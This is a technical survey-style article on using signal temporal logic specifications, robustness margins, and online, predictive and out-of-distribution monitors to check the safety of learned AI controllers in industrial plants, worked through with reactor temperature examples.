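# Specification satisfaction as a runtime safety criterion for AI controllers in industrial cyber-physical systems

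## AI controllers, plant specifications and what it means to satisfy one

An industrial cyber-physical system combines a physical process, called the plant, with the sensors, computers and actuators that control it. Robot cells and wind turbines are examples, as is a chemical reactor with its thermometers, control computer and cooling valves. In most of these systems, a conventional control program decides how far to open a valve or how hard to drive a motor. Some developers now replace that program with an AI controller, a learned policy, usually a neural network, that turns measurements directly into control actions. Specification satisfaction is one way of judging whether an AI controller is safe while it operates. Engineers write a specification of what the plant must do and must never do over time, in a language that a computer can evaluate, and a program checks the plant's measured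 behaviour against it.

### The control loop and the controllers in it

Control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the plant, the controller computes an action from the measurements and any target the operator has set, an actuator carries out the action, and the sensors measure the plant's new state. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a paper on correcting the actions of AI controllers, divides the system into the same four parts. A trajectory is the sequence of plant states over one run or a window of time. Trajectories matter more here than single actions because whether an action is safe usually depends on the state of the plant. For example, closing a cooling valve by a tenth is harmless when a reactor is cold but may start an accident when it is hot.

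Two conventional designs are common. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes its action from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. A model predictive controller uses a model of the plant to forecast the near future, picks the actions whose forecast scores best, and repeats this at the next step. An engineer can inspect the workings of either. For a PID loop around a plant with a good linear model, the engineer can also calculate whether a disturbance will die away or grow. Much of the confidence in conventional control rests on this calculation, called stability analysis.

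In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions in a simulated plant, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the controller's policy to increase the total reward over a run. Engineers design the reward to reflect what they want the controller to do. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, trained such controllers for nine simulated systems, including a chemical reactor, a steam condenser and several driving assistants. For the car-following system, they penalised the policy for breaching the safe distance and rewarded it for staying near the target speed. For an engine's fuel control, they gave more reward the closer the air-to-fuel ratio stayed to its reference value, and subtracted reward once the deviation passed a threshold.

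Because safety is only one term in the reward, a policy can earn a high average reward and still do something dangerous in a rare state. Training provides no stability analysis that would rule this out. Wang and colleagues list biased training data, insufficient training and noise among the causes of faulty actions. They add that the expert knowledge and mathematical analysis that support guarantees for conventional controllers are often hard to apply to learned ones.

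Neither type of controller was consistently safer when Song and colleagues ran the learned controllers and the original ones on 100 random input signals per system. On the strictest safety requirements, the conventional controllers did at least as well in seven of the nine systems, and the learned controllers did worse on a wind turbine and on automated parking. In the other two systems, the steam condenser and a water tank, the PID controllers overshot the permitted error and the learned controllers stayed within it. The tests were all simulated, and the team kept the best of several trained variants for each system, so the comparison probably slightly favors the learned controllers. Even so, the mixed results are hard to reconcile with any rule that trusts or distrusts a controller by its type. An operator needs a criterion for judging whether a particular controller is safe while it runs.

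There are several competing approaches to the safety of AI controllers. Operators can watch for unusual measurements or network outputs without a written requirement. Engineers can try to prove, before operation begins, that the controller and plant together never reach a dangerous state. They can also install an independent protection system that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, without evaluating the controller. The fourth approach, specification satisfaction, involves checking the plant's trajectory against a written requirement, both now and over the next seconds or minutes.

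### Writing the requirement in signal temporal logic

The requirement "The reactor must not overheat and must cool down soon" is too vague for a computer to check. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced a logic, now called signal temporal logic (STL), that makes such requirements exact. It extends an existing logic with real-time limits, whose basic statements are either true or false, by converting continuous measurements into such statements. Maler and Nickovic could automatically generate a checking program from an STL formula, and they tried a prototype on traces from Simulink, a simulation environment that many control engineers use.

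The smallest piece of an STL formula is a predicate, an inequality on the measurements at one instant, such as T ≤ 100 for a temperature T in °C. A predicate may combine several measurements in one function, provided the result is a single number to compare with a threshold. "Not", "and" and "or" join predicates in the ordinary way. Temporal operators then place them in time, each with an interval [a,b] that counts from the moment of evaluation:

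- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment between a and b.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one moment or more between a and b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ becomes true at some moment between a and b, and φ holds up to that moment.

Operators can sit inside one another, and most useful requirements need this. In a later paper Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal x that must settle after a disturbance. Its absolute value must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, it must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. In STL this becomes

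G(|x| < 6) and G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1)).

The arrow means "either the trigger does not rise, or what follows holds". The F sets the deadline for settling, and the G inside it sets the requirement to stay settled.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, consider only formulas in which every time interval has an upper bound, because these can be decided from a finite trajectory. The required length is the sum of the upper bounds of the nested intervals. For the settling requirement, that is 900 time units after the trigger, 600 for the deadline and 300 for the stay. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, address the separate problem of what can be concluded while the trajectory is still too short.

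### From a verdict to a margin

A complete trajectory either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but for a physical plant that verdict leaves out a lot of information. Donzé and Maler (2010) pointed out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a value just over a limit from one far over it, or an event that comes a moment late from one that never comes. This loss of information is serious when signals are noisy. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) drew two signals that both met the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One met it comfortably, while the other met it so narrowly that a little random noise was enough to make it fail.

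Their remedy was to measure a distance. Take the gap between two trajectories to be the largest difference between them at any one moment. If a trajectory satisfies the formula, its robustness is the distance to the nearest trajectory that violates it. If it violates the formula, its robustness is the distance to the nearest satisfying trajectory, with a minus sign in front. The definition is clean but hard to use, since for most formulas nobody can write down the set of all satisfying trajectories. Fainekos and Pappas therefore gave rules that assemble a number from the pieces of the formula, working for a closely related logic. Donzé and Maler restated them for STL. With ρ for robustness, the rules are these:

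- For a predicate, ρ is the margin. T ≤ 100 has robustness 100 − T, and T ≥ 60 has robustness T − 60.
- For "not φ", change the sign of ρ(φ).
- For "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two values. For "φ or ψ", take the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, take the minimum of ρ(φ) over the window.
- For F[a,b] φ, take the maximum of ρ(φ) over the window.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ, consider each moment t′ in the window at which ψ might take over. Take the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest value of ρ(φ) before t′. Then take the largest result over all choices of t′.

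The temporal rules apply the logical ones across time. "Always" joins all moments with "and", so it takes the minimum, while "eventually" joins them with "or", so it takes the maximum.

A positive result implies that the formula is satisfied, because each rule keeps the sign consistent with the truth value. If a predicate has a positive margin, its inequality holds. "And" and "always" take a minimum, which is positive only when every number in it is positive, so every part must hold. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum, which is positive when at least one number is, and they need only one part to hold. "Not" reverses both the sign and the truth value. Applying these rules outwards from the predicates extends the result to the whole formula. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a negative value implies violation.

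Fainekos and Pappas prove that strictly positive robustness implies satisfaction and strictly negative robustness implies violation, but they leave zero undecided. At exactly 100 °C, the requirement T ≤ 100 holds and its negation, T > 100, fails, yet both have robustness 0. Counting zero as satisfaction would therefore be correct for the requirement but wrong for its negation. In practice, an engineer would want a positive margin anyway.

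If a trajectory's robustness has magnitude r, then every trajectory whose predicate values differ from the original's by less than r at every moment gets the same verdict. Engineers can therefore allow for measurement error or small disturbances without checking each possible variation.

The piecewise rules can underestimate the true distance. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and is required always to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two bands permit anything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction. The rules return 1, because each band taken alone leaves a margin of 1 on its nearer side. They never overestimate the true distance, so any error is on the cautious side. For a satisfied formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", with any negations applied directly to the predicates, the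 computed number equals the true distance.

Calculating a robustness value also takes little computation. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) report in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the time required grows only in proportion to the number of samples in the trajectory. The calculation is this fast because it covers a single trajectory, so the result does not guarantee anything about the next one. No general algorithm can prove that every trajectory of a system satisfies an STL formula, even for quite simple classes of systems.

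### A reactor run, worked through

Suppose a thermometer records the temperature T of a reactor once a minute, from minute 0 to minute 5. The specification has two parts, which must both hold:

G[0,5](T ≤ 100 °C) and F[0,5](T ≤ 85 °C).

In words, the reactor must stay at or below 100 °C throughout the five minutes and cool to 85 °C or below at some point during them. The readings are 88, 93, 97, 94, 89 and 84 °C.

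| Minute | T (°C) | Margin to T ≤ 100 | Margin to T ≤ 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 12 | −3 |
| 1 | 93 | 7 | −8 |
| 2 | 97 | 3 | −12 |
| 3 | 94 | 6 | −9 |
| 4 | 89 | 11 | −4 |
| 5 | 84 | 16 | 1 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the third column, which is 3 and comes from the hottest reading, at minute 2. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the fourth column, which is 1 and comes from the last reading. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the whole specification has robustness 1 and the run satisfies it.

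That value of 1 is in degrees Celsius, so an operator can compare it with the thermometer's accuracy. If every reading is off by less than 1 °C, the true temperatures at those six moments also satisfy the specification. If the thermometer is only accurate to within 2 °C, the final temperature might have been 86 °C, in which case the reactor never cooled far enough.

The temperature could also have shot up and come back down between two readings. Fainekos and Pappas work out conditions under which a verdict on the samples carries over to the continuous signal. The main idea is that the signal must not be able to move further between samples than the robustness allows. Suppose physics limits this reactor to changes of 5 °C a minute. The highest peak consistent with the readings then comes just after minute 2, when the temperature could have climbed from 97 to 98 °C before falling to 94 °C,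 which is still within the limit. If the reactor can change by 10 °C a minute, the peak could have reached 100.5 °C, which is over the limit. One reading a minute is then too infrequent to support the verdict, and the engineer needs either faster sampling or a larger margin.

The margin in degrees also doesn't measure how close the run came to its deadline. Cooling arrived at minute 5, the last minute allowed. If the run had been one minute slower, the temperature at minute 5 would have been 89 degrees and the run would have failed. Donzé and Maler define a second measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

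The definition of "until" varies between papers, so an example is useful. A start-up rule requires the reactor to stay at or below 60 °C until the coolant reaches 15 °C or lower, which must happen within three minutes. At minutes 0 to 3, the reactor reads 52, 55, 58 and 64 °C, and the coolant reads 24, 19, 16 and 12 °C. The coolant is cold enough only at minute 3, with a margin of 3. Before then, the reactor's smallest margin is 2, at minute 2. Minute 3 therefore gives a value of 2, the smaller of the two margins. Earlier minutes give negative values because the coolant is still too warm, so the rule has robustness 2. The reactor's reading of 64 °C at minute 3 does not affect this result, because the limit applies only until the coolant is cold enough.

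Under another reading of "until", the first condition must still hold at the moment the second takes over. The 64 then counts, which rules out minute 3 as the takeover moment. The best remaining choice is minute 2, when the coolant is still one degree too warm, so the robustness drops to −1. Bartocci and colleagues mention this variation in a footnote, but here it determines whether the plant satisfied its start-up rule. Anyone who reuses a specification from another tool should check which version that tool computes.

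### Safety properties, deadlines and goals

The two parts of the reactor specification are different kinds of requirement. Staying at or below 100 °C throughout is a safety property, which means that a bad event, here overheating, must never happen. A single reading of 103 °C violates it, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Cooling to 85 °C within five minutes is a task goal with a deadline, and missing it may spoil a batch without hurting anyone.

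Robustness for the whole specification hides this difference. If the last reading were 86 instead of 84, the second part would fall to −1 and so would the whole, but the batch would only be slow. If the reading at minute 2 were 103 instead of 97, the whole would fall to −3, and this could be an emergency. The original run has a milder version of the problem. Its overall value of 1 came from the cooling goal, while the margin to overheating was 3, so an operator who saw only the 1 might think the reactor had come within a degree of its temperature limit. It seems better to compute the parts separately and let only the safety properties justify taking control from the AI controller.

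A specification should still include goals as well as safety limits. A controller that never starts the reaction will always keep the temperature below 100 °C, so it fully satisfies the safety property. Song and colleagues addressed this problem by sorting their requirements into classes, including hard safety, which has the form "always φ", and liveness, which has the form "eventually φ". They included liveness to catch controllers that meet the safety requirements passively, by being too conservative. In the car-following system, hard safety meant keeping the safe distance, and liveness meant reaching a speed of at least 1 at some point in the run. That speed requirement is very easy to meet, and every controller in the study satisfied its liveness requirement.

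Some requirements combine the operators "always" and "eventually". Under a steady-state requirement, "eventually, always φ", the plant must reach a good condition and stay in it for a given time. A resilience requirement, "always, if a disturbance occurs, then eventually φ", puts a time limit on recovery. An ordinary production run needs several of these requirements at once, which is one reason plant specifications grow long.

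Requirements cannot be sorted into safety requirements and goals by whether their formulas use G ("always") or F ("eventually"). For example, "After a high-pressure alarm, the relief valve opens within two seconds" contains an F, and few requirements in a plant matter more for safety. A trajectory can violate an "eventually" with a deadline at a definite moment, just as it can violate an "always". It cannot do so when there is no deadline, because the awaited event might still occur later, however long the plant has already run.

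A requirement can use the G operator without being about danger. For the chemical reactor in their benchmark, Song and colleagues wrote a hard-safety requirement that an error signal must not exceed 0.5 between time 25 and time 30 of the simulation. This requirement concerns accuracy near the end of the run and leaves the first 25 time units unconstrained. Whether a larger error would injure anyone or damage anything depends on the chemistry and the equipment, and an engineer who knows them has to judge this before the formula is written.

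## Checking the specification as the plant runs

The robustness calculation for the reactor used a complete five-minute run. An online monitor instead evaluates the specification on the part of the trajectory observed so far and updates its result with every new measurement. At minute 2, it must therefore produce a result with three of the six readings still to come.

The best argument for online monitoring is that it checks the actual plant. A proof made before operation applies to a mathematical model, and Bartocci and colleagues consider complete formal verification of cyber-physical systems impossible because practically exact models exist only for what happens inside a computer. Testing can use the real system, but only in scenarios chosen beforehand. Schirmer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), places monitoring between proof and testing.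 The requirement is as exact as in a proof, but the monitor checks only the trajectory the plant is following. A worn valve or an unmodeled disturbance can therefore affect the verdict as soon as it affects the measurements.

Online monitoring also requires very little knowledge of the controller. The monitor reads measurements, and sometimes actions, but does not need the network's weights or training data. A larger network does not make monitoring harder, and the same monitor still works after developers retrain the network or replace it with a PID controller. However, the monitor relies on correct sensors, timely data, and a formula that expresses the right requirement.

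Schirmer describes several ways to connect a monitor. Engineers can add physical lines that copy the signals, or add code that publishes them over an existing network. Ideally, the signals already travel over a shared bus, and the monitor can read them there without any change to the plant. A monitor on the control computer can read that computer's internal data and use the same clock. A monitor on separate hardware keeps working if the control computer fails, but it can read fewer signals and is harder to synchronise.

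### Satisfied, violated or undecided

*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes the classic monitor, which returns "true", "false" or "unknown" as a trajectory unfolds. It returns "unknown" when the trajectory could still either satisfy or violate the specification.

Deshmukh and colleagues replaced the single robustness value with an interval. Its ends are the lowest and highest robustness values that the completed trajectory could have, across all possible continuations. If the lower end is positive, every continuation satisfies the specification, so the monitor can already return "satisfied". If the upper end is negative, every continuation violates the specification and the verdict is "violated". Otherwise, the verdict is undecided.

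A monitor can compute the interval without listing the possible continuations. A predicate at a moment already observed has an exact margin, so both ends of its interval are equal. For a predicate at a future moment, the ends are the lowest and highest margins that are physically possible. The monitor then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For "not", it changes the sign of both ends and swaps them.

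The reactor had to stay at or below 100 °C for five minutes and cool to 85 °C at some point during them. At minute 2, the readings so far are 88, 93 and 97 °C. Suppose future temperatures can range from 20 to 150 °C. The margins to overheating so far are 12, 7 and 3, and each future margin lies between −50 and 80. "Always" takes the minimum, which is −50 in the worst case and 3 in the best case, because later readings cannot change the margin at minute 2. For the cooling goal, the margins so far are −3, −8 and −12, and each future margin lies between −65 and 65, so the maximum lies between −3 and 65. "And" takes the smaller of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends. The interval for the whole specification is therefore [−50, 3], which spans zero, so the verdict is undecided.

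| Readings so far (°C) | Stay at or below 100 | Cool to 85 | Whole specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88, 93, 97 | [−50, 3] | [−3, 65] | [−50, 3], undecided |
| 88, 93, 97, then 94 | [−50, 3] | [−3, 65] | [−50, 3], undecided |
| 88, 93, 97, then 101 | [−50, −1] | [−3, 65] | [−50, −1], violated |
| 88, 93, 97, 94, 89, 84 | [3, 3] | [1, 1] | [1, 1], satisfied |

A reading of 101 at minute 3 makes violation certain two minutes before the window closes, which is useful, but by then the reactor is already over its limit. The interval at minute 2 was [−50, 3] both for the run that then overheated and for the one that then cooled. When future readings can vary this widely, the upper end for an "always" requirement is the smallest margin so far, and the lower end stays at −50 until the last reading.

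Knowledge of the plant can narrow the interval. If the temperature cannot change by more than 5 °C a minute, it can reach at most 112 °C by minute 5, and the interval at minute 2 shrinks to [−12, 3], but the verdict is still undecided. An earlier warning requires a forecast of which continuations are likely.

A monitor can confirm an "eventually" requirement early, unlike a limit. A reading of 84 °C at minute 3, for example, would have shown that the cooling goal was met. But without further knowledge, the monitor can establish a violation only when the deadline passes. This is awkward for safety requirements with deadlines. If a relief valve must open within two seconds of an alarm, the monitor can't establish that it didn't until the two seconds have passed.

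The computed interval can also be wider than the true range of possible robustness values when two parts of a formula depend on the same future measurement, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give this range exactly. Suppose a badly written specification requires the temperature at minute 5 to be both at most 60 °C and at least 80 °C. Taken separately, the two parts have best margins of 40 and 70, so the rules return an upper end of 40 and an undecided verdict. But the best margin any single temperature can achieve for both parts together is −10, at 70 °C. The computed interval always contains the true range, so a definite verdict is still correct, but it may come later than necessary.

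Some monitoring tools give no verdict until the whole window is over. Selyunin, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Applying High-Level Synthesis for Synthesizing Hardware Runtime STL Monitors of Mission-Critical Properties*, rewrite each formula to refer only to the past, which makes it easy to build as a circuit. Their example requires a missile to receive a fire signal within four time steps of the launch signal, with no detonation for the next five. The rewritten formula looks back nine steps, so its verdict always arrives nine steps after the launch signal. In the reactor, such a monitor would report the 101 °C reading at minute 5 instead of minute 3. For a safety limit, engineers should choose a tool that gives early verdicts.

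### How the monitor keeps up

The simplest online monitor would repeat the entire calculation for every new reading. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this by storing the formula as a tree, with predicates at the leaves and the complete specification at the root. Each node keeps a list of the intervals it has already calculated for the times that still matter. A new reading changes a few entries at the leaves, and the program passes only these changes up the tree.

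Most of the remaining work is finding the minimum or maximum over a moving time window. The program uses a method by Lemire, which keeps only the values that could still be the minimum or maximum. Suppose a requirement concerns the smallest margin in the latest three readings, and the margins arrive in the order 12, 7, 3, 6, 11, 16. When 7 arrives, the program discards 12, because 12 is larger and will leave the window sooner. When 3 arrives, it discards 7 for the same reason. It keeps 6 and then 11, because each could become the minimum after 3 leaves the window. When 16 arrives, 3 leaves and the new minimum, 6, is already at the front of the list. Each value enters and leaves the list once, so the average work per reading doesn't grow with the length of the window. For intervals, the program keeps separate lists for the lower and upper ends.

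The memory a monitor needs depends on how many readings fit into the formula's time windows. At one reading per time unit, the monitor must store up to 900 readings for the earlier settling requirement. Some requirements with no time limit need less memory. To check "always T ≤ 100" for as long as the plant runs, the monitor stores one number, the smallest margin so far. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that a simple "until" without a time limit needs two stored values.

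One test of how much time the monitor adds used an industrial Simulink model of a diesel engine's air system, with more than 3,000 blocks. In 1,000 simulations that the monitor had to follow to the end, it raised the total time from 33.38 to 33.44 hours. With another setting of the same requirement, it stopped 801 of the 1,000 simulations early and cut the total to 26.2 hours. On student robotics exercises, recalculating everything at each step took about 13 to 84 times as long as the incremental method. The monitor added only a small share to the diesel model's running time partly because those simulations were slow. For a working plant, the relevant test is whether the calculation finishes before the next reading arrives.

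Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *mstlo*, timed a software library that can evaluate the same formula in several modes. They ran it on a laptop with 20,000 samples of an oscillating signal. The table gives the average time per sample in microseconds (µs). An "early verdict" is a result of true or false given as soon as the answer is certain.

| Requirement on signal x, one sample a second | Robustness after the full window | Early verdict | Robustness interval |
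|---|---|---|---|
| x between −0.5 and 0.5 now | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| For 1,000 s, whenever x > 0.5, x < 0 within 100 s | 0.29 | 0.27 | 469 |
| x < 0.5 until x < 0, within 1,000 s | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2,730 |

Intervals take much longer to compute because they often overlap, so the program can discard few of them and has to search the whole list. In a process plant with one reading a second, even 2,730 µs is negligible. On a robot arm with a thousand readings a second, it is almost three times the time available between readings, and a controller's embedded processor is probably slower than the laptop. For a plain safety limit, the early verdict comes at the same reading at which the interval's upper end turns negative, and it takes a tiny fraction of the time to compute. It doesn't give the margin, but an engineer could calculate the latest margin separately.

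Thomsen and colleagues also tried the library on a simulated incubator that keeps tempeh, a fermented soybean food, within a temperature range. If the temperature fell below the minimum, it had to recover within 360 seconds. They simulated someone opening the lid. The monitor correctly identified the violation, and its estimated memory use levelled off. Because the specification allowed 360 seconds for recovery, even a fast monitor could not have confirmed the violation until minutes after the lid opened.

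### Monitors in factories and aircraft

In factories, much of the difficulty is connecting the monitor to equipment from different manufacturers. Most industrial control programs run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that read inputs, execute a program and set outputs in a repeating cycle. *A Framework for Runtime Safety of Industrial Control Systems Through Runtime Verification* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring framework developed at East China Normal University with partners at Huawei and the signalling company Casco. The framework collects data through OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard, so one monitor can follow several controllers of different makes without interfering with their programs.

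The framework treats measurements as streams and calculates new streams from them, such as how long a signal has been on or whether two machines acted within the permitted time of each other. When it detects a violation, it can apply a correction intended to preserve or restore safety. Li and colleagues report that, in general case studies, it handled mixed devices, complex timing and cooperating controllers better than existing methods. This supports the claim that one monitor can cover a mixed factory, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a monitor could handle more kinds of requirement without preventing more accidents.

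*Programmable Logic Controllers Past Linear Temporal Logic for Monitoring Applications* (2022) adds one monitor that filters abnormal inputs before they reach the control program and another that checks the program's outputs before they drive the actuators. The reported time and memory overhead is tiny. The output check suits an AI controller particularly well because it treats the control program as a black box.

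In one of Schirmer's flight tests, the monitor checked the output of a neural network. A drone flew over a landing site where mannequins stood in for people. The network processed camera images about three times a second to detect people, while a conventional program processed depth images from a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, about 20 times a second to detect objects. The monitor confirmed a detected person only if the program had found an object inside the same region within the last 200 milliseconds. Schirmer shows one example where the monitor confirmed two real detections and another where it rejected a false one.

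This reduces false detections, but missing a person is the more dangerous error at a landing site. If the network doesn't detect someone, the monitor has nothing to check. If the LiDAR program misses a person whom the network found, the monitor rejects a correct detection. The specification could therefore make a landing less safe if the drone treated every rejected detection as empty ground. Requiring the network to account for every LiDAR object near the landing site would address the case where the network misses someone.

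Schirmer also simulated geofencing, in which an aircraft must stay inside a permitted area. The monitor compared the aircraft's path with the boundary and ended the flight when the aircraft entered a safety buffer. Two fixed-wing designs descended by parachute and stayed within their 400-metre buffer in every wind condition. A gyrocopter, whose unpowered rotor slows its descent, had a 1,200-metre buffer but overran it on some flights in strong wind. The monitor triggered as specified, but the specified buffer was too short for the distance the gyrocopter travelled after its engine stopped. Industrial engineers face the same problem when they set a temperature limit for a reactor that keeps heating after the cooling valve opens.

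In a flight with ten waypoints, another of Schirmer's monitors checked that the drone stayed within 10 metres of its planned path and reached each waypoint within a time limit. The drone left the path only after the last waypoint, when it flew home. A successful flight like this shows that the monitor runs on board and raises no needless alarms, but it shows little about how the monitor handles failures.

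Some of these monitors run as circuits. On an earlier flight, a German Aerospace Center drone carried a geofencing monitor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. According to Schirmer, the depth of the circuit fixes the calculation time, so engineers avoid the difficult job of working out a program's longest possible running time. Analyzing the specification also gives a fixed limit on memory. This predictability is probably worth more than speed for a safety function.

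*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) presents a circuit that could sit on the same chip as the processor it monitors. Engineers change the requirement by sending new instructions to the fixed circuit, which avoids the slow reconfiguration of an FPGA. In synthesis and simulation, a version for formulas with up to 16 true-or-false inputs occupies 0.55 mm² and handles 1.25 billion observations a second. That speed suits monitoring software on a processor and is far more than any reactor needs. The design gives no robustness values, and each time window covers at most 256 steps. At one reading a second, that is about four minutes, so engineers would have to chain several operators to express a ten-minute deadline.

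### Monitors that use no specification

Another kind of monitor checks for conditions that differ from those in which the controller learned. Its designers summarise measurements from training or normal operation, and the monitor raises an alarm when new data don't fit the summary. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection when the summary comes from training data, and anomaly detection when it comes from normal operation. A related method measures the model's uncertainty, for example by training several networks on the same data and checking how much their outputs differ.

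The hardest part of the specification approach is writing the specification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that developers cannot anticipate every event in an open environment, so any list of requirements will miss some dangers. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs doesn't need the list. It may also respond earlier than a specification check, because a controller can receive unfamiliar inputs for some time before the plant crosses a limit.

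Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, used such a monitor to choose between two controllers for a particle accelerator. The learned controller is fast but can perform badly when the accelerator changes. The alternative, extremum seeking, needs no model of the machine and keeps its adjustments within bounds. A neural network compresses each measurement of the beam's shape into a few numbers, and the monitor calculates how far these lie from the training data, relative to that data's spread. If the distance is too large, the system switches to extremum seeking. In the test, magnets moved and produced beam shapes absent from training, and a visualisation of the compressed data showed that the method identified them. The test covered only one type of change, chosen by the researchers, so it does not show how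 often the switch would fail on others.

For a single measurement, this distance is the difference from the training average divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a reactor controller was trained on temperatures with an average of 90 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the alarm threshold is a distance of 3. A reading of 76 °C has a distance of 3.5 and sets off the alarm, although the reactor is in no danger of overheating. A reading of 101 °C violates the specification but does not set off the alarm, because its distance is only 2.75. The distance measures how unusual a reading is and does not take into account the engineer's knowledge that 100 °C is dangerous.

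Detectors of this kind can need very little computation. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only two statistics, the average over a run and a measure of the run's similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests for reinforcement learning, this method needed about 600 times less computation than more elaborate detectors and was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competitors. The result suggests that simple statistics can detect many disturbances in a trajectory. But accuracy here measures how well a detector separates altered runs from normal ones, and an altered run may still be safe.

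Tests for out-of-distribution detectors are still developing. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) covers faulty sensors, disturbances and slow changes in the environment. It was motivated by the fact that existing benchmarks mostly use images or static data, where the controller's actions don't affect what comes next. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed a signal that compares how likely each change of state is forwards and backwards in time. The signal did not improve detection in tests designed to avoid inflated results. The paper also warns that no such alarm can guarantee safety, since a missed alarm may allow dangerous operation and false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore them.

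Each kind of monitor misses some failures. If the controller learned in training to act badly in an everyday state, an unfamiliar-input monitor raises no alarm while the reactor overheats, because the inputs are familiar. The specification monitor catches the overheating, but only when the temperature reaches the limit. If the thermometer sticks at 90 °C, the specification monitor keeps calculating a margin of 10 °C, whatever the real temperature is. An anomaly detector may pick up that the signal has stopped fluctuating. It may also flag the reactor's odd response to cooling when a raw material is contaminated, even if nobody wrote a requirement about contamination.

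It therefore makes sense to run both but respond to them differently. A violated safety requirement identifies a specific danger and can justify taking control away from the AI controller. An unfamiliar reading is a reason to check the sensors or run the plant more cautiously. It should trigger an automatic switch only where the replacement controller is safe and switching has little downside, as Saxena and Scheinker intend for their accelerator. Engineers can also turn what they learn from an anomaly into a requirement. After a thermometer sticks, for example, they can require its reading to change by at least a tenth of a degree every ten minutes, and the specification monitor will detect the next stuck thermometer.

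## Predicting whether the specification will be satisfied

At minute 2 of the reactor run, the online monitor gave the same interval whether the reactor later overheated or cooled, because the interval covered every physically possible continuation, including many that this controller would almost never produce. A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the trajectory and evaluates the specification on the observed and forecast parts together. It accepts the controller at that moment if the plant will probably still satisfy the specification when the window closes.

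An estimate made before operation can't replace a prediction made during the run, because it describes the average run. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, point out that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 can still produce an unsafe run. They give the example of a random system that satisfies its specification half the time. Before a run starts, no method can predict its outcome with better than 50% accuracy. After the monitor has observed the first 100 time steps, a forecast can often distinguish runs that will satisfy the specification from those that won't.

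Some predictive monitors calculate the possible futures from the plant's equations, and others learn to forecast from recorded trajectories.

### Working backwards from the plant's equations

Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume engineers know an equation x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), which gives the next state from the current state x_k and control input u_k. They call a situation feasible if at least one sequence of permitted inputs can still satisfy the specification. If no such sequence exists, violation is inevitable, and the monitor can raise the alarm before the plant crosses any limit.

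The calculation starts at the end of the window. The feasible states at the last step are those that meet the requirements in force at that moment. One step earlier, a state is feasible if it meets the requirements in force then and some input takes it into the next feasible set. For a requirement to stay always inside a region H, the rule is

X_k = H ∩ {x : f(x, u) lies in X_{k+1} for some permitted u}.

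The program repeats this step backward to the start of the window. A plant that has already reached its goal is less constrained than one that hasn't, so the program computes a separate set for each combination of goals that might still be open. It does all of this before operation. While the plant runs, the monitor only checks whether the current state belongs to the set for the goals still open, so it doesn't need to store the earlier trajectory.

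Suppose full cooling lowers the reactor's temperature by at most 5 °C a minute. To reach 85 °C at minute 5, the reactor must be no hotter than 90 °C at minute 4 and 95 °C at minute 3. The actual readings, 89 and 94 °C, are each one degree below the limit. If the reading at minute 3 had been 96 °C, the monitor could have reported two minutes before the deadline that the reactor would miss it.

In one of the team's own tests, a heated room had to reach 20 to 25 °C within 8 minutes and stay in that range from minute 10 to minute 15. Under their equation, a room at x °C will be at 0.86x + 4.4 °C a minute later if the heater valve is fully open and at 0.94x °C if it is closed. To reach 20 °C by minute 8, the room must be at least 18.1 °C at minute 7, 16.0 °C at minute 6, 13.5 °C at minute 5 and 10.5 °C at minute 4. In one simulated run, the monitor flagged failure as certain at minute 4, four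 minutes before the deadline.

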